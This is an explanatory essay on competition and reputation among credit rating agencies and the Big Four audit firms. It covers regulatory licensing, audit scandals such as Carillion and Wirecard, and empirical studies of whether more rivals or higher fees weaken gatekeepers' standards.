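The SEC created the NRSRO category in 1975 for a rule that let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. It did not want brokers relying on a firm that would rate anything AAA. It accepted Moody's, S&P and Fitch immediately but did not define the category. Its staff decided later applications one at a time, based mainly on whether the market already widely recognised the applicant. It was hard for an agency to gain that recognition when its ratings didn't count under the rules.

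Over the next 25 years the staff admitted only four more agencies, and by the end of 2000 mergers had brought the number back to three. Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, applied in 1998 and was admitted at the end of 2007. By then Congress had replaced the informal process with registration, but banks had already sold the worst mortgage bonds.

Rating agencies protected by law from new rivals can still compete with each other to be lenient. A bank usually needed two ratings and could leave out any one of the three agencies, so each agency had to please the banks, but none had to worry about a newcomer with better methods. The e-mails showing that managers at S&P and Moody's panicked over losing one deal are therefore consistent with this account, although they may seem to contradict it.

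Admitting more agencies might even have made things worse. If regulators accept a grade from any of ten agencies, an issuer that only wants permission will go to whichever is cheapest and most lenient. Partnoy wanted to abolish the licence and have regulators use credit spreads instead, the extra interest investors demand on a bond compared with a safe government bond. Spreads would have helped little in 2006, because investors were accepting very low ones on AAA mortgage bonds that later failed. Spreads also jump in a panic, so rules based on them could force banks to sell at the worst moment.

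### After Congress withdrew the licence

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other measures of risk. Bank regulators made their main changes in 2012 and 2013. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for brokers at the end of 2013 and from its rule for money market funds in 2015. American banks must now judge for themselves whether a borrower is likely to repay, although they may still consult ratings.

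If the licence had been the main reason for the three agencies' dominance, they should have lost market share. In 2012 they accounted for 96% of all ratings, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). At the end of 2018 they still had about 95%, and S&P alone had about half. The number of competitors was no longer the obstacle, since *Form NRSRO-CE Filings*, a list of documents filed with the SEC, shows that ten agencies submitted certifications in March 2026.

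The SEC's figures count every outstanding rating, including a huge number on government bonds, so they are slow to show changes in newer business. Smaller agencies have done better in structured finance. Bancroft (2026), in *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q*, reports that Morningstar DBRS gained share in rating mortgage bonds without government backing in the second quarter of 2026. Fitch, which had been the smallest of the big three in subprime bonds, ranked first in rating these mortgage bonds and bonds backed by other kinds of loan.

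Part of the licence remains. State insurance regulators still use ratings to set the capital that American insurers need, and European regulators still use them in bank rules. During the 2020 pandemic the Federal Reserve used ratings to decide which companies' bonds it would buy.

Investors also have their own rules. CalPERS, the Californian pension fund that had invested with Enron, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch ratings in several of its investment programmes, according to Open Banker, a newsletter that carries opinion pieces on finance. It says similar restrictions at other state pension funds affect more than $1 trillion of assets. The major bond indexes, which many funds copy, also rely on the three agencies' ratings. Congress can't repeal these rules, some of which may have grown out of the old regulations. But investors were writing ratings into their own rules in the 1920s, before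 any regulator did. The law probably strengthened the big agencies' position but wasn't the only reason for it.

### From eight audit firms to four

No regulator kept a closed list of audit firms. The number of giant firms shrank mainly because they merged.

| Year | Event | Giant firms left |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells with Touche Ross | 6 |
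| 1998 | Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand to form PwC | 5 |
| 2002 | Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies | 4 |

The firms said they had to grow because their clients were expanding abroad and wanted the same auditor everywhere. Size also let them spread the cost of training and technology over more work. KPMG and Ernst & Young planned to merge as well, but dropped the idea in 1998.

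GAO's 2003 study found that the Big Four audited 78% of American public companies, and that those clients made 99% of public companies' sales. The four firms still audit nearly all of the S&P 500.

The table gives more detailed figures for the UK, showing shares for 2024. They come from *Audit market and competition developments* (2025), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The FTSE 350 is an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, and public interest entities are a wider group of listed companies, banks and insurers.

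| UK market, 2024 | Big Four | All other firms |
|---|---|---|
| FTSE 350 audits | 87% | 13% |
| FTSE 350 audit fees | 98% | 2% |
| Audits of public interest entities | 60% | 40% |
| Audit fees from public interest entities | 91% | 9% |

By one measure, the smaller firms have grown quickly from their 22% share of public interest audits in 2020, but most of the clients they have gained are small. In the FTSE 350, a Big Four client pays its auditor roughly seven times as much on average as a client of another firm. Among the 100 largest companies, Deloitte, KPMG and PwC had 25 audits each in May 2026, EY had 22 and mid-sized firms had three, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026).

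Companies have practical reasons for preferring the Big Four. When Britain's Competition Commission surveyed FTSE 350 companies, finance directors and audit committee chairs most often mentioned the firms' size, international coverage and knowledge of the company's industry. PYMNTS's *Big Four influence could restrict competition in the audit market* reports that the commission also worried that many of the people who choose auditors had worked for the Big Four.

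A smaller firm that wants to compete has to hire specialists and build an international network before it has the clients to pay for them. A mistake on a big audit can also be very expensive. Grant Thornton, one of the largest firms outside the Big Four, retreated from large British audits after regulators fined it for poor work. By July 2026 it was trying to return and wanted tougher regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (2026).

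### When four firms are really one or two

A company often has fewer than four audit firms to choose from. Independence rules stop a firm from auditing its own work, so a firm that recently designed a company's accounting systems or valued its assets usually can't become that company's auditor.

Suppose Deloitte audits a bank, EY plans its taxes and PwC is installing its accounting software. If the bank has to replace Deloitte, only KPMG can start at once, and KPMG may already audit the bank's main competitor or lack the right specialists. In 2008, 82% of large American companies told GAO that they could choose among three firms at most.

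Companies could avoid some of this by buying their consulting elsewhere. The FRC advises them to plan ahead so that non-audit work doesn't rule out potential auditors. But a finance director who needs a tax adviser today may not care much who can bid for the audit in five years.

### Too few to fail

Regulators hesitate to destroy one of only four firms. If one closed, all its clients would need a new auditor at the same time, and independence rules would bar some of them from hiring any of the remaining three. Andersen's clients in 2002 had four other giant firms to approach.

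The US Justice Department faced this problem in 2005, when KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in tax. KPMG paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge without a trial if the firm kept to the agreement. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

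Regulators' reluctance to close one of the few large audit firms caps the penalty they can credibly threaten. Suppose closure would cost a firm's partners $10 billion, but regulators will never impose more than a $500 million fine. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected penalty for approving false accounts falls from $1 billion to $50 million. Enron paid Andersen slightly more than $50 million in 2000 alone. Lawsuits and departing clients can add to the cost, but clients have few other firms to choose from.

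Regulators are less cautious with small firms. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, from auditing public companies, after finding that it had ignored professional standards in its audits for more than 1,500 filings. Its clients had to find new auditors quickly, but they had many small firms to choose from.

### Carillion, Wirecard and Evergrande

Three of the Big Four have since had an audit scandal large enough to compare with Enron's. Carillion, a British construction and outsourcing company, collapsed in January 2018 with nearly £7 billion of liabilities and £29 million in cash. KPMG had audited it for 19 years. In March 2017 KPMG approved accounts that showed a healthy profit, and in July Carillion announced an £845 million write-down on its contracts. The FRC fined KPMG £21 million in 2023 over its Carillion audits.

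The other big firms had also worked for Carillion. Deloitte was its internal auditor and EY advised on its attempted rescue. When the official receiver needed a large firm to help wind the company up, he chose PwC, the only one of the four without a current contract there. Members of Parliament who investigated the collapse called the Big Four a "cosy club".

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. A trustee supposedly held the money in bank accounts in Asia. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, and the *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the bank directly. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other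 public interest entities.

Chinese regulators found that the main subsidiary of the property developer Evergrande had overstated its revenue by 564 billion yuan (about $78 billion) in 2019 and 2020, largely by recording apartment sales too early. PwC had audited the group for more than a decade before resigning in January 2023. In 2024 the regulators fined PwC's mainland Chinese firm 441 million yuan and suspended it for six months.

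A fifth or sixth giant firm probably would not have prevented these failures. EY's most basic mistake was to leave out a check that every auditor learns in training, and it could have done the same in a market with 20 large firms. BF Borgers worked in the most crowded part of the American market, and its audits were worse. None of the three companies seems to have wanted a stricter auditor but been unable to find one. Carillion's directors could have invited other firms to bid, but they kept KPMG for 19 years.

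At Wirecard, as at Enron, a competitor helped once it was hired to investigate. After newspaper reports of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned a special investigation from KPMG, which reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the company's past revenue. EY then refused to sign the accounts for 2019.

Concentration better explains the penalties. KPMG's £21 million fine was a record for the FRC, but it was less than the £29 million in fees that Carillion had paid KPMG over 19 years. China's suspension of PwC was harsher, and many of the firm's clients there left. So a regulator can punish a giant firm severely, although the suspension was temporary and applied only in China.

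### Attempts to change the market

British and European authorities have tried to make companies change auditors more often. The Competition Commission decided in 2013 that FTSE 350 companies should put their audits out to tender at least every ten years. An EU regulation that took effect in 2016 requires listed companies, banks and insurers to replace their auditor after ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or to 24 if it has two auditors working jointly. Germany abolished its extensions after the Wirecard scandal. Britain kept a 20-year limit, with a tender required after ten years.

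Rotation could improve audits even if no other firm enters the market. A new auditor has no past approvals to defend, and an auditor who knows a competitor will soon go through the same books has more reason to be careful. But rotation has done little to reduce concentration. According to the FRC, 29 FTSE 350 companies changed auditor in 2024, all from one Big Four firm to another. The FRC cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, since only some companies have an opportunity to switch in any year.

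Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had replaced the Competition Commission, took a more direct approach in April 2019, proposing that most FTSE 350 companies be required to have two auditors, at least one from outside the Big Four. The two would share the work and both sign the opinion, so smaller firms could gain experience of large audits without taking one on alone. The CMA also wanted the Big Four to run their audit and consulting businesses separately, with different managers and accounts, and a regulator to supervise how companies' audit committees choose auditors.

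France has required joint audits for decades. They helped Mazars, a French firm, grow large enough to share the audits of some of the country's biggest companies, though most of those companies still have at least one Big Four auditor. Joint audits cost more, and each firm may assume that the other has checked something. The company also chooses and pays both auditors, so people who think the main problem is that clients reward leniency expect little benefit from a second auditor.

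The CMA's review was one of four major British reviews in 2018 and 2019, according to Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform*. The FRC persuaded the Big Four to separate their audit businesses voluntarily, but most of the other proposals needed a new law. Ministers planned a bill to create a stronger regulator and, according to Grogan-Fenn's *Regulation Regression* (2026), increase competition.

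In January 2026 the government gave up on the package. The responsible minister explained in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that some of the reforms would raise costs for business, that audits had improved since Carillion, and that Parliament was short of time (McDougall, 2026). He still hoped to put the FRC on a proper legal footing later.

Gill, in *The government is wrong to ditch plans*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, accepts that the FRC has improved. But he says it still has no power to promote competition among auditors and depends on voluntary contributions from the industry for nearly 40% of its income. The FRC's inspections give some support to the minister's second reason, since they show that audits have improved since 2018. They also show that the largest firms audit public interest entities better than smaller firms do, which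 weakens the case for raising standards by moving work away from the Big Four.

British policy has since turned to reducing the number of audits. In September 2026, the UK government's *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* proposed exempting some medium-sized companies from audit. None of its central proposals would bring new firms into the market for auditing large companies. The exemption could cover companies with turnover of up to £54 million (Umesh, 2026, *UK consultation considers wider audit exemption for medium-sized firms*).

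The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales opposes it. As Umesh (2026) reports in *Corporate reporting reforms must protect business trust, ICAEW warns*, the institute argues that a company gains nothing from saving the audit fee if its bank charges more for loans. The institute's members stand to lose fees, but lenders do use audited accounts. A company could still choose an audit if its bank wanted one. The consultation closed on November 30, and the government aims to publish the outcome within six months.

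## The view that reputation and liability usually keep experts honest

Defenders of the old argument about reputation think their critics struggle to explain why most audits never lead to a scandal. Companies pay the experts who judge them, yet lenders and shareholders still rely on those experts' opinions. The defenders argue that an expert usually has far more to lose from a false opinion than any client can offer for one. They treat Enron and the mortgage ratings as lapses and look for what had weakened the penalties.

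People who hold this view also doubt that companies generally want lenient experts. A company pays less to raise money when investors trust its accounts, so an honest manager gains by hiring an auditor known for refusing to approve bad accounts. Many American companies bought audits before the Securities Act of 1933 required any company to. On this view, companies pay auditors in order to gain investors' trust, which an auditor who approves anything cannot provide.

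### The bond a large audit firm posts

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave the argument its standard form in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). She started from the profit an auditor expects to make on its existing clients in future years. Skinner and Srinivasan, in *Audit quality and auditor reputation*, point out that a company changing auditors has to search for a new firm, which must then learn at some expense what the old one already knew. The existing auditor can therefore charge a little more than its work costs and still keep the client.

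A client can pressure its auditor by threatening to leave, which would end the auditor's future profits from that client. But the auditor expects similar profits from all its other clients, and it could lose them if its leniency came to light. The profits from those other clients work like a bond, a deposit that someone forfeits for breaking a promise.

Suppose each of an auditor's clients is worth $1 million in future profits, and one threatens to leave unless the auditor accepts false figures. The auditor loses that client if it refuses, and runs a 5% risk of exposure if it agrees. The table gives the expected value of the auditor's business in each case, in millions of dollars.

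| Number of clients | Refuse | Agree, if exposure drives away every client | Agree, if exposure drives away one client in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| 100 | 99 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 950 | 995 |

If exposure would drive away every client, an audit firm with fewer than 20 clients does better by agreeing to a dishonest report, while a firm with 1,000 clients would end up $49 million worse off. If only a tenth of the clients would leave, refusing is more profitable only for a firm with more than 200 clients. DeAngelo concluded that large firms are more independent than small ones, which is nearly the opposite of what critics of the Big Four believe.

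The calculation assumes that clients are all the same size and that the firm decides as a single person would. Neither was true of Andersen, where the partners closest to Enron had staked their careers on one account and owned only a small part of the bond.

The argument also implies that reputation works poorly when there is too much competition or too little. The bond consists of profits above cost, so a firm has nothing to lose if competitors push fees down to cost. A firm with no competitors also has nothing to lose, because its clients have nowhere else to go even if it is disgraced. Someone who trusts reputation should therefore want a few profitable firms and some real alternatives, which is roughly what both industries had.

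### Why corporate ratings held up

In a 2014 working paper, Cole and Cooley made a similar case for rating agencies. In their model, reputation makes agencies give sound ratings even though issuers pay for them. Issuers can still distort the information investors get by withholding some ratings. Cole and Cooley blame bad ratings more on regulators' reliance on ratings than on who pays for them.

The best evidence for this view is the record on ordinary corporate bonds. Hickman's study of bonds from 1900 to 1943 found that those with lower grades defaulted more often, and this remained true after issuers began paying for ratings. In S&P's records since 1981, fewer than 2% of companies rated BBB defaulted within five years, compared with about one in six of those rated B. An even more useful comparison is within Moody's, whose Baa corporate bonds defaulted far less often than its Baa CDO bonds.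 The issuer paid in both cases, so payment by issuers alone can't be enough to ruin a rating.

DeAngelo's reasoning suggests why the two markets differed. Thousands of companies sell bonds, and few of them matter much to an agency's income, whereas a dozen banks arranged most subprime deals. But corporate bonds are also easier to rate. The borrower publishes accounts, the default record goes back a century, and a fall in house prices doesn't hit every company at once. The comparison therefore can't show how much better corporate ratings were because of reputation and how much because the bonds were easier to rate.

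Ranking is also a lenient test, because an agency could raise every grade by one notch without changing the order. And a single late downgrade like Enron's barely affects a long-run default table.

### Consulting fees and bad accounts

If clients can buy leniency, the clients that pay their auditors the most should have the worst accounts. For most of auditing's history, nobody outside the firms could check this, because companies didn't publish what they paid. In November 2000 the SEC required them to disclose their audit and non-audit fees each year.

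Before the first disclosures, the SEC thought that only a little over a quarter of companies bought non-audit services from their auditors. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, more than 95% of the 3,074 companies in the first large sample did, and these services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, used that sample to look for companies that had adjusted their profits towards a target, usually without breaking any rule. One sign is a profit that just meets analysts' forecast or beats it by a cent. If analysts expect $1.00 a share and the true figure is 99 cents, a manager has a strong reason to find one more cent. Companies with high consulting fees were less likely than others to miss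 the forecast narrowly and more likely to meet it or beat it by a cent. Moving a typical company from the lowest quarter of the sample to the highest, ranked by consulting's share of the fees it paid its auditor, raised its chance of doing so by 8%.

The other sign was in accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash its operations brought in. A company that reports a profit of $10 million but took in only $7 million has accruals of $3 million. If similar companies in its industry would lead us to expect $2 million, the remaining $1 million probably reflects its managers' choices, such as counting a sale early. These unexplained accruals were larger at companies that bought more consulting.

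Two of the results fit less well. High-fee companies were no more likely than others to report a slight rise in profit over the previous year, another common target. Companies that paid more for the audit itself also showed fewer signs of managed profits. A dollar of audit fees is worth as much to the auditor as a dollar of consulting fees, so if dependence on the client were the only problem, both should do harm. Perhaps the higher audit fees paid for more checking.

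Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, used a harder measure of bad accounts, the restatement, in which a company admits that accounts it has already published were wrong. They compared the fees of companies that had restated with those of similar companies that had not, using detailed figures for 1995 to 2000. Companies that paid their auditor to design financial information systems or to do internal auditing, two services that Congress had just banned auditors from selling to audit clients, were not significantly more likely to restate. Companies that bought more tax services restated less often, possibly because tax work teaches an auditor about the business. But companies that spent more on non-audit services they had not itemised restated more often. These associations came mainly from the larger companies.

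A restatement is stronger evidence of misstated earnings than a profit that beats forecasts by a penny, because the company has admitted the error. But restatements reveal only the errors that someone found, so a lenient auditor who escapes detection looks the same in this data as a strict one.

Ashbaugh and colleagues re-examined the study by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson and got different results. They adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, because a fast-growing company can have unusual accruals and a large consulting bill without any manipulation. They also found no statistically significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. The original finding depended heavily on the design of the test.

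Older data also support the defenders. The SEC had required companies to disclose their use of non-audit services once before, from 1978 until early 1982. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2013), in *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality*, collected the disclosures for 1978 to 1980. Companies that bought more non-audit services were less likely to report a suspiciously small earnings surprise, and those that bought information systems from their auditor also had smaller unexplained accruals. These were years when auditors' independence should have suffered, because the profession had just lost its bans on bidding and soliciting, audit fees were falling steeply, and audit partners ran the consulting business. Accounts did not get worse after the disclosure rule ended. Koh and colleagues think auditors learned useful things from the consulting, though they admit that companies keen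 on good accounts may have bought more systems.

Palmrose, one of the defenders, had an interest in the question because she held a professorship named after PricewaterhouseCoopers. She criticised the SEC for implying that large non-audit fees are enough to show a lack of independence. She was probably right, judging by the evidence about average companies.

However, averages over thousands of companies reveal little about the handful of enormous accounts where the reputation argument is weakest. These averages may also miss what happens inside an audit firm's local offices. Notre Dame Business' *SHIFTING FEES AND INCREASING RESTATEMENTS* describes a later study of 561 audit offices between 2004 and 2013, after Congress had restricted consulting. As audit fees fell, offices concentrated more on selling other services, and their clients restated their financial results more often. The cause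 may have been distraction more than dependence on any one client.

### Did investors punish Andersen's other clients?

Concern for reputation deters misconduct only if experts lose business when their reputation is damaged. For an auditor, that means losing other clients, who have little reason to leave unless investors penalise them for staying. Andersen's disgrace let economists test whether investors would.

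On January 10, 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that, over three days, the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell by a statistically significant amount relative to what market movements would predict. Shares in clients of the Houston office fell further. The 284 companies studied lost an average of about $37 million each in market value, or more than $10 billion in all. Investors seemed to trust these companies' accounts less because Andersen had audited them, as the reputation mechanism would predict. But shares in clients that paid Andersen more for consulting did not fall further, so investors don't seem to have treated those fees as a warning.

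Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, found that a sharp drop in oil prices at the same time, combined with Andersen's mix of clients, explained the difference between its clients and those of the other four large firms. Andersen audited a different mix of industries, and its Houston office had many energy clients, which also explained the gap between Houston and its other offices. The paper found little sign of a reputation effect on two other dates in the Enron affair. Karen Nelson had also co-written the study that linked consulting to managed profits, so her work did not consistently favor either side.

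Their objection is strong, because shares of companies in the same industry mostly fall on the same days. But it doesn't prove that investors ignored the scandal. Some may have marked down Andersen's clients gradually over the autumn, which a three-day window would miss. Option prices also provide evidence, because they show how widely traders expect a share to swing. *Implied Volatilities and Auditor Reputation* (2005) reports that expected swings grew for Andersen's clients relative to those of the other giant firms, which is consistent with traders becoming less sure of the accounts. Some of that increase could also have occurred because Andersen had a disproportionate number of energy companies among its clients.

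Later evidence suggests that investors care about an auditor's reputation. Ege, Wang and Xu (2020), in *Does the Business Press Inform Investors of the Value of Big 4 Audits?*, found that when the business press criticised one of the Big Four, its clients' shares fell on the day of the news. Share prices also responded less to those clients' reported profits, and more shareholders voted against keeping the firm as auditor. The penalty therefore exists, but the Andersen studies leave it doubtful that it is anywhere near large enough to make clients leave without an indictment.

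### When the threat of lawsuits faded

The law professor John Coffee accepts most of the reputation argument but thinks it left out a change in incentives. He argues in *Understanding Enron* that during the 1990s experts could expect to lose less and gain more by going along with a dishonest client, and that this unsurprisingly led to more managed profits and more restatements.

The cost fell because suing an auditor became harder. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that investors could not use the main federal law against securities fraud to sue people who had only helped with a fraud, even knowingly. The next year Congress required investors to give much more detail before a suit could proceed. It also limited most defendants to their own share of the damages. Previously an auditor might have had to pay all the damages if its client was bankrupt, which is usually when investors sue.

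The benefit rose because of consulting. Between 1993 and 1999, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, spending on non-audit services grew by 26% a year and spending on audits by 9%. At those rates, consulting quadrupled in six years while auditing grew by about two thirds. In *Accounting For Bad Accounting*, an interview in Multinational Monitor, Coffee said that an auditor would once have been irrational to risk its reputation for a client that provided less than 1% of its revenue. By the late 1990s, in Coffee's account, auditors saw the audit as a way to reach the finance director and sell more lucrative services.

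Consulting also gave clients a less visible way to put pressure on their auditors. A public company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it, and investors ask why, but it can cancel a consulting contract without telling anyone.

Lower liability and more consulting work could together lead an auditor to approve false accounts, even if neither change would do so alone. Suppose approval carries a 5% risk of a lawsuit over $100 million of losses, and keeping the client happy is worth $1 million. If the auditor is liable for the whole sum, its expected cost is $5 million and it refuses. If a new law limits its liability to a 30% share, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million and it still refuses. It also refuses if the law stays the same but consulting raises the client's value to $4 million. With both changes, the client's $4 million value exceeds the $1.5 million expected cost and the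 auditor approves the accounts, though the lawmakers and the consultants would each have seen little harm in their own change.

Coffee's account explains the timing of the accounting scandals better than DeAngelo's, since Andersen was just as large in 1985. But it is hard to prove, because managers also had far more to gain from a high share price in the 1990s, as companies increasingly paid them in stock options. They would have pressed their auditors harder under any liability rule. The account also fits auditors better than rating agencies, which already had little reason to fear lawsuits because American courts had generally treated ratings as opinions protected as free speech.

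In 2009 Congress considered but did not pass a bill that would have let investors again sue those who help commit fraud. *Testimony of Professor John C. Coffee, Jr* (2009) supported the idea but proposed capping damages. A limited penalty might well deter the Big Four audit firms more than a ruinous one, because courts and regulators would be more willing to impose it.

### Building a reputation and then spending it

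An expert with a good reputation may choose to sacrifice it for profit. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found in *Rating the raters* that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

A rough calculation shows why reputation restrains an agency less when complex products bring in more of its revenue. Suppose an agency takes in $100 million a year. Lenient ratings would increase its complex business by half, but carry a 10% risk of exposure that would cost it two years' revenue, an expected penalty of $20 million. If complex products bring in $10 million, leniency gains the agency $5 million, which is less than the expected penalty. If they bring in $50 million, it gains $25 million, which is more. Moody's and S&P were both close to the second case by 2007.

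Investors in the model can't tell whether an agency is always honest or honest only when that is profitable. An agency with a doubtful reputation rates honestly for a while, because each sound rating earns it more trust. Once investors trust it, further honesty adds little, and its approval is worth most to an issuer with a bad bond. If its reputation is good enough and most of its income comes from complex products, the agency in the model always inflates ratings, so a long record of honesty would be a poor reason to scrutinize it less.

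As evidence, Mathis and colleagues show that the share of subprime mortgage bonds rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote, after allowing for other differences between the deals. The rise could mean that agencies were using up their reputations by inflating ratings, but it could also mean that years of rising house prices had honestly convinced them the bonds were safe. The case for the model therefore depends more on its logic than on this test.

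Bar-Isaac and Shapiro add in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the value of a reputation changes with the economy, because it depends on fee income, default rates and the competition for analysts, whom an agency may have to replace just when banks are hiring. Together, these arguments support a much narrower claim than the original, that reputation disciplines experts at some times and in some lines of business, and is weakest where a new and profitable product has just taken off.

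### How Standard & Poor's won back a market

In July 2011, S&P suffered the kind of damage that the theory relies on in the market for "fusion" bonds, which are commercial mortgage bonds backed by a mix of large and small loans. The previous December, S&P had changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its loan payments, and the new method tended to require less protection for investors. But the reports it gave investors still showed figures from the old method.

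Investors noticed and asked questions. On July 27, S&P announced a review, and the next day it withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was almost complete. This delayed the sale for weeks and infuriated the bank and the buyers. For more than a year afterwards, no bank hired S&P to rate a fusion bond.

*Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) examines what S&P did next. In September 2012, S&P published new criteria that gave its analysts more discretion and that some investors called lenient. Within weeks, JPMorgan hired S&P for a deal and included three other agencies, apparently to reassure buyers who were uneasy about S&P.

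Most of these bonds had ratings from several agencies, so one can compare S&P's rating of a tranche with Moody's or Fitch's. An earlier draft, *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016), covers 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014. Before the mistake, S&P had never disagreed with Moody's or Fitch about a tranche they both rated, though the market was closed for much of that time and the comparison includes only 24 deals. Afterwards, S&P's ratings were about a tenth of a notch higher on average, equivalent to rating one tranche in ten a notch higher. The gap was between a fifth and a quarter of a notch without the tranches that every agency rated AAA, which S&P could not have rated any higher.

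S&P was generous where it had most to gain. Its leniency was clear for large deals and for the banks that sold the most bonds, but too small to detect with confidence for the rest. In other kinds of commercial mortgage bond, where S&P had made no such mistake, neither its ratings nor its share of the business changed relative to its rivals'. The leniency coincided with a partial recovery in S&P's business. Compared with Moody's and Fitch, its share of fusion deals had dropped by 70 percentage points during its absence, and the shortfall narrowed to 43 points after it returned.

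Baghai and Becker caution that S&P may also have cut its prices. None of the bonds issued after the mistake had defaulted by 2016, so nobody could yet say whether S&P had become too lenient or the other agencies were too strict. A believer in reputation could also fairly point out that even a desperate agency loosened its standards by only a fraction of a notch.

### Whose good opinion a gatekeeper needs

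The first half of the S&P story supports the reputation argument, because the agency lost a whole market almost immediately after a mistake. The second half is harder to reconcile with it. Under that argument, an expert that has lost the public's trust should try to regain it by being stricter, but S&P regained some of its business while giving higher ratings.

A rating agency has one reputation with investors, who want accurate grades, and another with banks, who want it to approve deals on time without asking for too much protection. The same act can improve one reputation and damage the other, a problem that Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, calls double reputation. The banks' opinion matters more when a few of them bring in most of the work. At Andersen, Carl Bass lost his work on Enron because he had a reputation for strictness.

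Investors influence the choice only indirectly. They have to learn that an expert was lenient, and then pay less for the securities it has approved. The issuer has a financial reason to hire someone stricter only if it loses more from that lower price than it gains from the favourable opinion. JPMorgan's decision to hire three other agencies suggests that investors had some influence in 2012, though they could not keep S&P off the deal.

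A regulator can penalize a rating agency without waiting for issuers to act. In January 2015, S&P paid about $58 million to settle SEC charges over its conduct in this market and its monitoring of home-loan bonds, and another $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. The SEC also barred S&P from rating fusion bonds for a year because it had misled investors. Banks had previously shut S&P out in 2011, after it withdrew a rating in the middle of a sale.

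## Do more rivals raise or lower standards?

Members of Congress thought the rating agencies had too little competition even before the mortgage bonds failed. A 2005 bill was titled the Credit Rating Agency Duopoly Relief Act. The law that passed, the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, replaced the SEC's closed list with open registration for agencies with three years' experience and some large investors as users. Sibthorpe writes in *Finishing What Congress Started* that Congress wanted to improve ratings through accountability, transparency and competition. He works for Morningstar DBRS, one of the agencies that hoped to gain from it.

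Congress could have looked at an earlier case. Fitch had been taking corporate bond business from S&P and Moody's for a decade.

### What happened when Fitch grew

Fitch was a minor agency until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. In 1997 it merged with IBCA, which specialised in rating banks, and in 2000 it bought two smaller agencies. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

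Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate and from 8% to 28% in construction, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea, road and pipeline transport. If competition affected S&P and Moody's, their ratings should have changed more in real estate than in transport.

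The simplest sign of lower standards would be higher ratings. When Fitch's market share in an industry was 14 percentage points higher, S&P's ratings of companies in that industry were about 0.19 notches higher on average, as if one company in five had moved up a notch. Comparing each company only with itself over time and adjusting for its finances reduced the effect to the equivalent of about one company in nine, and the result was only marginally significant. The effect was stronger for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a better rating.

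Becker and Milbourn also checked how closely ratings matched bond yields. The link between the two was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch's share was high, at about 31%, than in those where it was low, at about 13%.

In their best-known result, companies that S&P rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. The line between the two grades, S&P's most important, seemed to have lost most of its power to predict default.

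The ratio is less alarming when split into its parts. The published estimates imply roughly these default rates:

| Fitch's share of the industry | Speculative-grade companies that defaulted | Investment-grade companies that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Low (13%) | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| High (31%) | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Most of the change came from fewer defaults among speculative-grade companies. Lenient ratings should have had the opposite effect, because moving the best of these companies up to investment grade would leave a weaker group behind. A likelier reason is that Fitch's share was highest in the later years, when fewer companies were defaulting, and this calculation did not adjust for the year. It also relied on very few defaults, since only 40 of the 186 companies that defaulted had been investment grade three years earlier.

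The finding doesn't depend entirely on that ratio. After adjusting for year, industry and each company's finances, Becker and Milbourn still found that the link between ratings and defaults was almost two thirds weaker where Fitch's share was high. But when they let the link vary by year and industry, the estimated effect of competition fell by about half and was only marginally significant.

### Did competition cause the change?

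Fitch didn't choose its industries at random. If it grew fastest in industries that were becoming safer, ratings there would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising. Companies' accounts also predicted default about as well where Fitch's share was high as where it was low, so Fitch had apparently not favored industries whose risks were hard to judge.

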